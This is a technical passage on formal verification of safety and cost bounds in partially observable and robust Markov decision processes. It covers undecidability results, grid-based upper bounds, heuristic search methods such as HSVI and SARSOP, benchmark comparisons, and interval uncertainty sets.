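A safety margin does not help in general. Bertrand and colleagues cite a result by Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) that, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm can always tell whether the largest probability of reaching the target is at least 1 − ε or at most ε, even when one of the two is known to hold. With ε = 0.01, no general method distinguishes systems that an attacker can almost certainly break from systems that are almost certainly safe. A program that always estimates this probability as 1/2 is wrong by at most 1/2, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error for all POMDPs.

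It follows that no algorithm can calculate how much memory an adversary needs to come close to the worst case. If an algorithm could calculate how many steps are enough, checking all plans of that length would approximate the worst case. A designer who assumes a memory limit therefore has no general way to check that it is large enough.

### The smallest probability can be approximated

Bertrand and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the minimum probability of reaching a goal in any POMDP to any desired accuracy. The algorithm first finds the sets of states from which some policy can avoid the goal forever, even when its only information is that the current state is in the set. Whether a set qualifies depends only on which transitions are possible.

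The algorithm then explores the belief MDP from the initial belief, stopping at any belief that gives one of these sets probability at least 1 − ε. From there, a policy can keep the probability of reaching the goal at or below ε, so treating that probability as 0 causes an error of at most ε. In the example with q1 and q2, q1 alone is such a set. For ε = 1/8, the exploration ends at the third identical observation, where q1 has probability 13/14.

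From every other belief, all policies have at least a fixed positive probability of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. The probability that a run is still undecided therefore falls to 0 as the exploration continues. The proof's formula for the fixed probability gives about 10^-173 for five states, a smallest transition probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, so the theorem does not guarantee a practical running time.

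The argument fails for the largest probability because a policy that tries to reach Bad may delay to improve its belief before it acts, whereas a policy that tries to avoid the goal succeeds by delaying forever. Exploring finitely many beliefs may not show whether a longer delay would make reaching Bad more likely.

This suggests a way to prove some limits on harm. If every policy ends the run with probability 1, either in Bad or in a safe final state, then the largest probability of harm is 1 minus the smallest probability of a safe ending. The algorithm for approximating the smallest probability can therefore approximate the largest probability of harm too. This covers any mission that has at least some fixed positive probability of being ended by a shutdown at every step, provided that the real system shuts down in this way.

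Approximating the true value to within smaller and smaller ε eventually shows which side of the threshold it is on, unless it equals the threshold exactly. Because of this exception, the threshold question is undecidable for the smallest probability as well.

### Expected costs with hidden states

Whether the smallest expected cost of reaching a target can be approximated depends on the sign of the costs. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues prove that it can be if every action before the target has a positive whole-number cost. The result also covers positive fractions, since multiplying all costs by a common denominator makes them whole.

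Because costs are positive, a run that has not reached the target after k steps has cost at least k. If the smallest expected cost is C, the policy that the algorithm builds for k steps therefore has a probability of at most C/k of missing the target in that time. For C = 20 and k = 2,000, this probability is at most 1%.

The algorithm calculates the smallest expected cost of the first k steps, T, using only actions after which some policy can still reach the target with probability 1. For runs that are not yet finished, it then switches to a fallback policy that reaches the target with probability 1 and has expected cost at most U. If α is the probability of needing the fallback,

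T ≤ C ≤ T + α × U.

As k grows, α × U falls to 0 and the two bounds meet. T alone is a sound lower bound on the cost of every policy.

The number of steps can be double-exponential in the size of the model. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues prove this with hidden loops whose lengths are prime numbers. Suppose the loops have lengths 2, 3 and 5, and the agent starts in one at random without knowing which. To finish without risk, it must wait to take the final action until it would be at the end of its loop in all three cases, which first happens after 29 moves. Each move sends it back to the start with probability 1/2, and the final action fails half the time. The agent therefore needs about 2^30 attempts on average, more than a billion, although the model has only 13 states.

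The costs must be positive. Suppose that every action costs 0, except that a final "stop" costs 1 outside Bad. The smallest expected cost is then 1 minus the largest probability of reaching Bad, which no algorithm can approximate. A model used to compute a lower bound on an attacker's effort should therefore assign some cost to waiting.

When costs can be negative, even whether the smallest expected total cost is finite can be undecidable. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues construct a model in which the agent can test a sequence of actions on a hidden automaton any number of times. Each test costs −1 if the automaton ends in a success state and 1 if it doesn't, and leaving costs 1. If some sequence succeeds with probability 0.51, each test has an expected cost of −0.02, so 5,000 tests followed by leaving have an expected total cost of −99, and more tests lower it without limit. If no sequence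 succeeds with probability above 1/2, the agent does best to leave at once, at a cost of 1. The smallest expected total cost is therefore either −∞ or 1, and no algorithm can always tell which.

The proof by Bertrand and colleagues also helps with budgets, which limit the largest expected cost. Assume that costs are non-negative and that endless runs have infinite cost. If the run can reach a state from which some observation-based policy avoids the target forever, the largest expected cost is infinite. An algorithm can check for this case. Otherwise, there is a fixed number of steps within which every policy reaches the target with at least some fixed probability, and this holds for each successive block of that length. Long runs are then so rare that an algorithm can ignore their cost beyond some point with a known error.

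### What this means for the four thresholds

The table combines these results with benchmark values from Bork and colleagues. Endless runs have infinite cost.

| Requirement | Worst-case value | Can an algorithm approximate it? | Benchmark | Full sight | Observations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm | largest probability | no | Crypt | 1 | 0.33 |
| Minimum chance of success | smallest probability | yes | Crypt | 0 | 0.33 |
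| Budget | largest expected cost | yes, if no cost is negative | Netw-p | 566 | 557 |
| Floor | smallest expected cost | yes, if all costs are positive | Rocks | 16.5 | 20 |

A program can eventually find any violation of these four requirements, under the conditions on costs in the table. It can also eventually prove a true bound for the last three, unless the worst-case value exactly equals the threshold. For a limit on harm, a true bound may be unprovable even when the actual value is far below the threshold.

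If the lock allows unlimited tries, the largest probability of a break-in is 1, which does not measure how hard the lock is to open. A designer may be able to use a more informative requirement, a lower bound on the average number of tries an attacker needs, which is 5,000.5 for this lock. This bound does not exclude early success, since an attacker who tries a new code each time opens the lock within three tries with probability 3/10,000.

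### Revealing POMDPs

Some restrictions on what is hidden make it possible to compute the largest probability to any accuracy. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which every possible move has a positive probability of producing a signal that reveals the new state. For example, an intruder who normally cannot see a guard may have a small chance at each step of learning the exact state, including the guard's position. After such a signal, the belief assigns probability 1 to a single state.

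For revealing POMDPs, the largest probability of reaching a target can be approximated in exponential time. The result extends to parity objectives, which can express every requirement in linear temporal logic, such as visiting a charging point again and again. In a revealing POMDP, some policy reaches a target with probability 1 whenever policies can come arbitrarily close to 1. For POMDPs in general, deciding whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, while whether policies can come arbitrarily close to 1 is undecidable.

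Belly and colleagues had earlier studied the same class together with a larger one, called weakly revealing. In a weakly revealing POMDP, under every policy, the trace determines the exact state infinitely often with probability 1. One example is a system that keeps resetting and signals each reset. In one family of models with n + 2 states, at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps must pass before the trace can determine the exact state. To decide whether some policy meets a temporal requirement with probability 1, their algorithms use a finite MDP that records which states are possible but not their probabilities.

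A revealing model can also give a sound bound for a system that reveals nothing. Adding occasional announcements cannot hurt an attacker, who can ignore them, so an upper bound for the new model also holds for the original. It may be much tighter than the bound for an attacker who sees the whole state. But making the announcements rarer cannot always bring the bound down to the true value, because that would provide the approximation that Madani and colleagues ruled out.

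These results assume that one party makes all the choices using one set of observations. Belly and colleagues show that revelations are not enough to make the corresponding problems decidable for two-player games with partial information.

### Posterior-deterministic POMDPs

Fijalkow and colleagues study posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the next observation leave at most one possible next state. An observer who learns the state therefore knows it from then on, and the number of states that are possible given the trace never increases.

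The lock belongs to this class because its code never changes. A version of the Tiger problem, a standard example in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors, also belongs to it. The agent can listen, which gives unreliable information, or open a door, which ends the run. If each sound points to the correct door with probability 0.85, one sound gives a belief of 0.85, two that agree give 0.97, and three that agree give 0.994. By listening longer, the agent can bring the probability of choosing the safe door arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy achieves exactly 1.

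The nine-state example is not in the class, since action a can lead from s0 to either s1 or s2 under the same observation. A model in which a guard moves at random out of sight is also not in the class, because an intruder who once knew the guard's position soon loses track of it. That model may still be revealing if the intruder sometimes learns the exact state.

The algorithm by Fijalkow and colleagues approximates the maximum probability of reaching a target in any posterior-deterministic POMDP. It explores the belief MDP and handles differently the parts where the set of possible states can recur forever. In some of these parts, the observations gradually distinguish the possible states, so a policy that stays long enough can tell them apart with arbitrarily high confidence. In the others, the observations don't help distinguish the states, and only finitely many beliefs can occur.

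If the value is known to be either at least v + ε or below v, deciding which is true provably takes at most triple-exponential time. A triple-exponential function such as 2^(2^(2^n)) is already about 10^77 for n = 3, though particular models may need far less time than the bound allows.

Delayed observations are easier to handle. If an attacker sees every state a fixed number of steps late, the last state seen and the actions taken since then contain everything the attacker knows about the current state. There are finitely many such combinations, so the POMDP reduces to a finite MDP, and the certificates for finite MDPs apply unchanged.

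## Proving bounds for partially observable models

No algorithm can prove every true limit on harm in a POMDP, but existing tools prove many of them by computing upper and lower bounds on the worst-case value, which is the largest probability of reaching Bad. The upper bound comes from a simplified model that gives the adversary more information than it would really have, and any concrete observation-based policy provides a lower bound. If the upper bound is at or below the threshold, every policy meets the requirement, including policies with unlimited memory. If the lower bound is above the threshold, the policy that achieves it violates the requirement. Otherwise, the tool has to tighten the bounds.

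### Mixing beliefs gives an upper bound

Suppose an intruder does not know whether a building's alarm is on. If it is on, the intruder gets in with probability 0.2, whatever they do. If it is off, a guard leaves one of two doors unlocked as the intruder approaches, the front door with probability 5/8 and the back door with probability 3/8. The intruder can try one door, and gets in with probability 0.8 if that door is unlocked.

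An intruder who could see everything would get in with probability 0.2 if the alarm is on and 0.8 if it is off. These are upper bounds for the real intruder at the two certain beliefs. At the belief (0.75, 0.25), where the alarm is probably on, averaging them gives the bound

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

Averaging is sound because the worst-case value is a convex function of the belief. Under a fixed observation-based policy, the probability of reaching Bad from belief b is Σ_s b(s) × p(s), where p(s) is the probability from hidden state s. Plotted against the belief, each policy therefore gives a straight line. The worst-case value is the upper edge of all these lines, so between any two beliefs it never rises above the straight line that joins its values there. If b is a weighted average of beliefs b₁, …, bₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ, then

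V(b) ≤ w₁ V(b₁) + … + wₙ V(bₙ),

and the inequality still holds if upper bounds replace the values on the right.

More beliefs give a tighter bound. At the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), the intruder does best to try the front door, which succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 5/8 × 0.8 = 0.35. The belief (0.75, 0.25) lies halfway between the midpoint and certainty that the alarm is on, so the new bound is

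0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.275.

The new bound of 0.275 proves a limit of 0.3, which the first bound could not. It is exact here because trying the front door from this belief succeeds with the same probability.

Interpolation is equivalent to giving the adversary a hint. In the last step, it is as if someone told the intruder either "the alarm is on" or "the chances are even", each with probability 1/2. The intruder's average belief is still (0.75, 0.25), and the hint cannot lower the probability of getting in because the intruder can ignore it.

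### A finite model built on a grid

Lovejoy used this property in 1991 to replace the infinite belief MDP with a finite one, and Norman, Parker and Zou brought the method into PRISM in 2017. The states of the finite model are a chosen set of beliefs, usually a regular grid in which every probability is a multiple of 1/η for some resolution η. After an action and an observation, Bayes' rule gives a new belief, which usually lies between grid points. The finite model then moves to one of the surrounding grid points, with the interpolation weights as probabilities. Any algorithm for finite MDPs can compute this model's largest probability of reaching Bad, which is an upper bound on the POMDP's.

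A checker could verify such a bound the same way as an MDP bound. The certificate would list the interpolation weights and one value per grid belief. The checker would recompute the new beliefs in exact fractions and apply the Bellman operator once.

The drawback is the size of the grid. For 15 states with the same observation, a resolution of 4 gives 3,060 grid beliefs, and a resolution of 12 gives about 9.7 million. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes that the grid grows exponentially and becomes unusable when beliefs range over thousands of states. A program can save memory by building only the grid beliefs that a run can reach and using a fine grid only where it matters.

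### The refinement loop

In 2020, Bork and colleagues added a procedure to Storm that makes these decisions automatically.

1. The program starts with a coarse grid of resolution 3.
2. It explores the grid model outward from the initial belief, and at each belief either adds the successors or stops.
3. Where it stops, it makes a cut-off. It sends the run to Bad with probability Σ_s b(s) × x(s), where x(s) is the largest probability of reaching Bad from s for a policy that sees every state, and to a safe final state otherwise.
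4. It computes the largest probability of reaching Bad in the resulting finite MDP by optimistic value iteration.
5. If this bound is at most λ, the program stops with a proof. Otherwise it refines the grid, reconnects beliefs to closer neighbours, explores some of the beliefs it had cut off, and computes a new bound.

Each round produces a sound bound, so a user can stop the program at any time. The program refines the grid first for observations whose beliefs lie far from their neighbours. It explores a belief only if the upper and lower bounds there differ by more than a set tolerance and a nearly optimal policy from the previous round reaches it. The tolerance starts at 10%, and the program divides it by four after every round.

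Cut-offs alone would often fail. In the nine-state example, a policy that can see the state reaches the target from s5 and s6 with probability 1, so a cut-off at a belief over these two states gives the useless bound of 1. Exploring further doesn't help much, because each step produces a new belief and these beliefs approach a limit slowly. The grid solves this by merging these beliefs. Cut-offs are useful elsewhere because they let the program ignore regions that a good policy never visits.

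### Proving a cost floor

For the smallest expected cost, the directions of the bounds are reversed. Each policy's expected cost is again linear in the belief, but the smallest cost is the minimum of these linear functions and is therefore concave, so interpolation gives a lower bound. If the program has proved lower bounds of 4 and 8 at two beliefs that are each certain of one state, the expected cost at the belief (0.75, 0.25) is at least 5. Cut-offs use the smallest expected cost under full observability, which is also a lower bound because hiding information cannot reduce the expected cost. A concrete policy now gives an upper bound. For all four kinds of threshold, the simplified model still provides the proof and a concrete policy provides the violation.

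The Grid benchmark shows how much a proof can tighten a bound by accounting for the hidden state. A robot starts in a random cell of a 4 × 4 grid and must reach a target in the corner without seeing its position. Each move costs 1 and fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it is. A robot that sees its position takes a shortest route, averaging 3.2 moves, so its expected cost is 3.2/0.9, about 3.56. This is also a valid but weak lower bound on the blind robot's expected cost.

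| Method in the 2020 tests | Result for Grid | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full sight | floor of 3.56 | – |
| Storm, resolution 4 | floor of 4.06 | under 1 second |
| Storm, resolution 12 | floor of 4.59 | 264 seconds |
| Storm, refinement loop | floor of 4.61 | out of memory after 4 rounds |
| Storm, concrete policy | cost of at most 4.7 | within 60 seconds |

The proof covers every observation-based policy, so the blind robot's expected cost cannot be below 4.61. A required lower bound of 4.6 therefore holds, while 4.75 fails and 4.65 remains undecided, even though the model has only 17 states. The last finite model that Bork and colleagues built to approximate it had about four million states, and each run could use at most 32 GB of memory. If the robot's moves never fail, only finitely many beliefs are reachable, and Storm finds the exact expected cost of 4.13 in under a second.

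The loop can also find the exact value when infinitely many beliefs are reachable. In Rocks, a rover has to collect certain rocks without knowing which ones, using a noisy sensor that adds to the total cost with each use. The model has 6,553 states, and its smallest cost would be 16.5 if the rover could observe the full state. After nine rounds, the loop produced a finite model of about 50,000 states that it could not refine further, which proved that the smallest cost is exactly 20. Rocks has almost 400 times as many states as Grid, so the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

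### Bounds from concrete policies

A lower bound on the largest probability can be computed from a single policy, but a good policy may be hard to find. Interpolating between beliefs does not give a lower bound, because the straight line lies above the convex curve. Bork and colleagues developed two other techniques in 2022.

The first is again a cut-off. The program explores part of the belief MDP without a grid, and wherever it stops, it assumes that the adversary switches to a fixed observation-based policy. If that policy reaches Bad with probability u(s) from state s, the cut-off value of belief b is Σ_s b(s) × u(s). In the alarm example, the fixed policy might be to try the back door. This policy succeeds with probability 0.2 if the alarm is on and 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.3 if it is off, so the cut-off value at (0.75, 0.25) is 0.225, compared with a true value of 0.275. The bound from the whole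 exploration is at least as good as the fixed policy's value and often much better, since the adversary follows that policy only after a cut-off.

The second technique, belief clipping, helps when beliefs approach a limit without reaching it. Suppose a machine is either ready or not, and both states look the same. Each time the agent waits, an unready machine becomes ready with probability 1/2. Pressing the button ends the run and earns a reward of 1 if the machine is ready and 0 if it isn't. After two waits, the belief is 1/4 for unready and 3/4 for ready, and every further wait gives a new belief. Clipping removes the 1/4 and rescales the rest, which leaves the certain belief "ready", worth 1. The agent can always act as if the machine were ready, so

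value ≥ 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The true value is 1 because the agent can wait as long as it likes, and clipping after ten waits already gives 1 − 1/1024. In general, the removed probability is assigned the smallest reward that any policy could earn from there, even one that observes the full state. The tool chooses which belief to clip to by solving a mixed-integer program that minimises the removed probability.

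In the tests, most bounds from these methods were within 10% of the best bound from the other side. Clipping lowered the cost of the best known policy from 38 to 20 for Rocks and from 44 to 26 for a larger version, and both results match the proved lower bounds. On most other models it helped little and took much longer, and Bork and colleagues conclude that it generally does not improve on plain cut-offs. Clipping is particularly weak for minimising costs, because the part it removes is counted at the largest possible cost, which is infinite if some policy never finishes. On Grid, the policy cost was 4.78 with or without clipping.

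Bounds from different tools can be combined because each is valid on its own. For a network model with about 20,000 states, Storm's cut-offs gave a policy with a cost of 11.9, far above the best lower bound of 6.72, which Storm's refinement loop had proved. But PRISM had found a policy with a cost of 6.77 in the 2020 tests, which is within 1% of that bound.

### Why planners need discounting

Planning researchers have long had algorithms that maintain both upper and lower bounds on the optimal value. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) introduced one called HSVI. It stores the upper bound as a set of beliefs with values, between which it interpolates, and the lower bound as a set of linear functions of the belief, each giving the value of a policy. In each trial, HSVI starts from the initial belief, follows the action with the highest upper bound and the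 observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds, and then updates the bounds at the beliefs it visited. It stops when the bounds at the initial belief differ by at most ε, and returns a policy at most ε worse than the best one. Algorithms of this type are called point-based because they update the bounds only at selected beliefs. Smith and Simmons refined HSVI in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2005).

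The guarantee depends on discounting. A trial ends at step t when the upper and lower bounds there differ by at most ε × γ^(−t), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this tolerance exceeds 1 after 90 steps. Bounds on a probability differ by at most 1, so every trial for probabilities ends by then. Discounting multiplies the error left at that depth by γ^t on the way back to the start, so it has little effect there. With γ = 1, the tolerance never grows, and a trial can go on forever.

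Bouton and colleagues nevertheless set the discount factor to 1 in SARSOP, a point-based planner related to HSVI. Without discounting, its two bounds remain sound but are not guaranteed to meet. For a rover model with 12,545 states, SARSOP determined a success probability of 0.99 to within 0.001 in 77.5 seconds. For a drone model with only 2,402 states, it reached its memory limit after about three and a half hours, with a gap of 0.019 between the bounds. Beliefs in the drone model spread over many more states because they have to cover every place where an unseen ground agent might be.

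In 2024, Ho and colleagues tested SARSOP with several discount factors and a limit of 900 seconds per run. In Refuel6, a robot that can't see its position has to reach a target before it runs out of energy, and in Grid-av 20 it has to avoid five obstacles on a 20 × 20 grid. The table gives the lower and upper bounds that SARSOP returned.

| Discount factor | Refuel6 (true value 0.672) | Grid-av 20 (true value about 0.782) |
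|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.32 to 0.33 | 0.155 to 0.212 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 to 0.39 | 0.332 to 0.38 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.63 | 0.709 to 0.721 |
| 0.99999 | 0.20 to 0.98 | 0.781 to 0.782 |
| 1 − 10^-16 | 0.18 to 0.98 | 0 to 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.98, SARSOP reports that the probability of reaching the target in Refuel6 is at most 0.33, less than half its true value. If the target were a harmful state, a user could wrongly conclude that the probability of reaching it is at most 0.4. Discount factors close to 1 make the error negligible, but the upper and lower bounds may then stay far apart. Discounting is safe for lower bounds on cost. It can only reduce non-negative costs, so a lower bound on the discounted cost is also a lower bound on the real cost.

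### Heuristic search without discounting

*Goal-HSVI* (Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee, 2018) adapts the search to undiscounted costs. It assumes that every step before the target has a positive cost and that the target is reachable from every state. It identifies three reasons why the original algorithm can fail.

HSVI's initial upper bound may be infinite because it comes from policies that repeat one action forever, which may never reach the target. Goal-HSVI instead starts from the policy that picks actions uniformly at random, which always reaches the target eventually.

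The search may also put off an expensive step forever. In one example, the agent can finish at an expected cost of about 50 or postpone at a cost of 1, and postponing never makes finishing cheaper. The lower bound for postponing starts at 6 and never reaches 50 during the trial, so the search keeps postponing. Goal-HSVI prevents this by limiting the length of each trial. As in the algorithm by Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, positive costs make very long runs too rare to affect the average much. For example, trials of 780 steps are enough if the random policy costs at most 20 from any state, each step costs at least 1, the permitted error is 1, and the bounds are within 0.5 of each other at the end of every shorter run.

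Finally, the search may repeat the same sequence of actions and observations in every trial without making progress. Goal-HSVI keeps a list of the sequences it has finished with and avoids them.

With these changes, the two bounds provably converge. Since every move in Grid costs 1, a program with enough time and memory could close the gap between 4.61 and 4.7. An older planner for the same problem, RTDP-Bel, also uses a grid of beliefs, but it rounds each belief to a grid point instead of interpolating. Its values often lead to good policies, but they may be above or below the true cost, so they can't serve as bounds.

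Ho and colleagues extended the search to the maximum probability of reaching a target, where no penalty on moves discourages long runs. Their algorithm, HSVI-RP, merges equal beliefs into a graph, gradually lengthens its trials, and favours actions and observations it has rarely explored. It also has to handle end components, where a policy can circulate among several beliefs forever and an upper bound of 1 at each belief keeps the others at 1, as with the waiting robot in the corridor. HSVI-RP therefore occasionally resets the upper bounds inside the explored graph to the lower bounds, keeps the upper bounds at the graph's outer edge, and runs value iteration until it converges to the smallest values consistent with that edge. A strict proof would need one of the sound stopping rules for finite MDPs here.

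### Where the bounds meet

The next table compares results for the largest probability of reaching a target. The 2020 figures come from tests by Bork and colleagues, which limited most runs to one hour and 32 GB of memory. The 2024 figures are the best lower and upper bounds from any method in the comparison by Ho and colleagues, which set a limit of two hours and 32 GB.

| Benchmark | States | Full sight | Bounds in 2020 | Bounds in 2024 |
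|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nrp8 | 125 | 1 | 0.12 (exact) | 0.125 to 0.125 |
| Refuel6 | 208 | 0.98 | 0.67 (exact) | 0.672 to 0.672 |
| Refuel8 | 470 | 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.445 to 0.446 |
| Drone 4-2 | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.971 to 0.974 |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.890 to 0.942 |
| Refuel20 | 6,834 | – | not tested | 0.328 to 0.999 |

The target in Nrp8 is a security failure in which a dishonest recipient obtains information through a protocol and then denies having taken part.

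The progress on Refuel8 came from a better search. Storm's refinement loop ran out of memory with an upper bound of 0.58, and a later run lowered the bound to 0.509 with about 11 million beliefs. HSVI-RP proved an upper bound of 0.446 in 20 seconds with about 3,700 beliefs. On Grid-av 20, which has 401 states, HSVI-RP narrowed the value to between 0.782 and 0.783 in 33 seconds, while the other methods left a range of 0.667 to 1.

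A program can also use the upper bound to determine when to stop. SAYNT, which combines Storm's exploration with a search for finite-state controllers, found a nearly optimal policy for Refuel8 in 91 seconds. It still ran for the full two hours because it had only lower bounds and could not establish that little improvement was possible.

On both Drone models, SAYNT found better policies than HSVI-RP, and Storm found better upper bounds. In Drone 4-1, where the drone sees a moving obstacle only within a radius of 1, HSVI-RP's lower and upper bounds were still 0.884 and 0.957 after two hours. Ho and colleagues suspect that large end components make the upper bounds uninformative in the Drone models. On Refuel20, HSVI-RP's upper bound hardly moved from its initial level, so the bounds do not settle whether the true value is above 0.5.

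The refinement loop can also be the wrong choice for an easy model. For the larger version of Crypt, the loop had proved an upper bound of only 0.94 after half an hour, while Storm found the exact value of 0.2 within seconds by solving the finite belief MDP directly. Checking first whether the number of reachable beliefs is finite can avoid this.

### Why some gaps never close

If a program tries policies with more and more memory, its lower bound converges to the largest probability on every POMDP. If some refinement method also made the upper bound converge on every POMDP, the program could run until the two bounds were within 0.01 of each other, and so approximate the largest probability for any POMDP. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no program can do this. So for every refinement method there are POMDPs on which the upper bound stays above the largest probability by a fixed amount,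 however long the program runs.

No method can guarantee convergence to the largest probability for every POMDP, although Ho and colleagues describe PRISM's grid method as having a convergence guarantee. Fijalkow and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the bounds of PRISM and Storm are not, in general, guaranteed to converge. HSVI-RP's lower bound provably converges if some optimal policy needs only finite memory, but its upper bound may not converge even then.

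A finer grid can fail because every jump to a grid point gives the adversary a little information that it would not have in the real system. Refining the grid makes each of these hints smaller, but an adversary with no time limit can collect as many as it needs.

The rounding error can be bounded when there is a deadline. Asadi and colleagues consider the probability of becoming certain, within T steps, that the system is in a target state. They round each belief to a nearby grid point with the same possible states, which moves it by a total of at most n/k, where n is the number of states and k is the resolution. If k is at least (T + 1) × n/ε, the total error over all steps is at most ε. For 17 states, 50 steps and ε = 0.01, this requires a resolution of 86,700, and a full grid at that resolution is far too large for any program to store. The required resolution grows with T, and without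 a deadline the formula gives no finite value.

An open gap in a benchmark usually has a more ordinary cause. On Refuel8, for example, a different method closed the gap within four years. For some models, theory shows in advance that the gap can be closed. In the version of the rover problem that Bouton and colleagues use, the rover's moves never fail and the rocks never change, so the model is posterior-deterministic. The algorithm by Fijalkow and colleagues would therefore close the gap for any probability of reaching a target. It removes small probabilities from beliefs, which resembles clipping, but additional rules ensure that both bounds converge. The Drone models are outside this class because the obstacle moves at random while it is out of sight. If a gap remains on these models after two hours, a user cannot tell from the bounds alone whether a longer run would close it.

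## Environments that also choose the probabilities

The proofs so far assume exact transition probabilities. In practice most are estimates, and a proof for one set of numbers may fail for slightly different ones. Suppose trials of the corridor robot show only that going fast has a crash probability p between 0.05 and 0.15. If someone always blocks the doorway, the robot's overall crash probability is 2p/(1 + p). This is 0.182 for p = 0.1 but 0.261 for p = 0.15, so a proof of the 0.2 limit that assumes p = 0.1 does not cover the whole range. The limit holds only if p is at most 1/9, about 0.111.

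Small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long run. In the board game that Volk and colleagues model, each face of the die has probability 1/6, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. If each face may have any probability from 5/36 to 7/36, the players can guarantee a winning probability of only 0.4315. With the most favourable die in that range, they can reach 0.7961.

### Uncertainty sets and intervals

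A robust MDP replaces the single transition function of an MDP with an uncertainty set, which contains every transition function regarded as possible. The environment, often called "nature", picks from the set. In an interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and the environment may pick any probabilities within the bounds that add up to 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys these models and the algorithms for them.

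Let U(s, a) be the set of distributions allowed for action a in state s. For the largest probability of reaching Bad, the robust Bellman operator computes

x(s) = max over a in A(s) of max over P in U(s, a) of Σ_t P(t) × x(t).

This operator differs from the ordinary one only in the inner maximum over P. If a controller picks the actions to keep the probability low, the outer maximum becomes a minimum and the model becomes a game.

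When both choices are adversarial, an interval MDP is an ordinary MDP with more actions. The sum is linear in P, so its maximum lies at a corner of U(s, a), and each corner can serve as a separate action. Going fast becomes two actions, one with crash probability 0.05 and one with 0.15. The certificates for finite MDPs therefore still work. The vector (0.27, 0.135) proves a limit of 0.27, because going fast now gives at most 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.135 = 0.265 and a blocked doorway gives 0.135.

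The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states, so programs avoid listing them. For intervals, Suilen and colleagues describe a quicker method:

1. Sort the next states by value, with the most harmful first.
2. Give each next state its lower bound.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state up to its upper bound until nothing is left.

Suppose an action can lead to a crash, a repair or the goal, with the values and ranges below.

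| Next state | Value | Allowed range | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Repair | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Goal | 0 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. The program adds 0.1 to the crash, which brings it to its upper bound, and the other 0.15 to the repair. The goal stays at its lower bound. The largest value is 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25. For the smallest value, the program sorts the states in the opposite order.

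Another common uncertainty set limits the total error across a distribution to d. The worst choice then moves up to d/2 of the probability from the least harmful next states to the most harmful one.

Most algorithms also require a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition, which ensures that all models in the set have the same graph. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) makes this assumption for its interval models. Without it, a small change in a transition probability can change the answer abruptly. For example, a robot that leaves a loop with probability 0.001 at each step will eventually leave with probability 1, but if that probability may be 0, the robot may never leave. Suilen and colleagues point to statistical methods that avoid this requirement for intervals.

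### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman operator treats the probabilities of each action separately, which is correct only if the environment can choose them separately. An uncertainty set with this property is called (s, a)-rectangular. In an s-rectangular set, the environment chooses independently in each state, but the probabilities of different actions in the same state may depend on the same unknown number. Interval MDPs are (s, a)-rectangular.

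The worst case can depend heavily on whether the environment chooses the probabilities in each state separately. Suppose a coin is tossed twice, in different states of the model, and Bad is heads followed by tails. The probability of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the environment chooses it separately for each toss, it picks 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and the worst-case probability of Bad is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. If both tosses have the same probability of heads p, the probability of Bad is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

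The bound of 0.81 is still sound for a single coin, because the rectangular set includes every shared bias. But it is too pessimistic to prove a limit of 0.3, even though that limit holds. Testing only the two extreme biases gives 0.09 for each, which is too low because the worst case is a fair coin.

Shared unknowns are common in practice. Cubuktepe and colleagues give the example of a drone delivering a package in uncertain weather. The same wind affects the drone at every location, so treating each location's probabilities as independent describes the situation poorly.

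Computing the exact worst case with shared unknowns is NP-hard, even for one fixed policy and a convex uncertainty set, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents a proof, which encodes the search for a round trip that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once.

1. The n vertices are the states, and the environment may give any probabilities to the edges out of each vertex. The states are linked by one condition, that the probabilities of the edges into each vertex also add up to 1.
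2. Each visit to the start earns a reward of 1, discounted by γ at each step, and the environment tries to keep the total low.
3. Because of the link between the states, the run returns to the start after at most n steps on average. The total reward is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ).
4. The environment can achieve this minimum only if every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if the graph has such a round trip.

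For rectangular sets, the known complexity of computing an exact answer depends on whether the policy is fixed. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Pérez (2026) studies discounted rewards with uncertainty sets given by linear inequalities. If the set is (s, a)-rectangular, evaluating a fixed memoryless policy takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy guarantees a given reward is in NP, so a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets, the best known upper bound is polynomial space. A polynomial-time algorithm for the decision problem would also solve parity games, a class of infinite two-player games, in polynomial time. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time was still an open question in April 2026.

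### Fixed and changing environments

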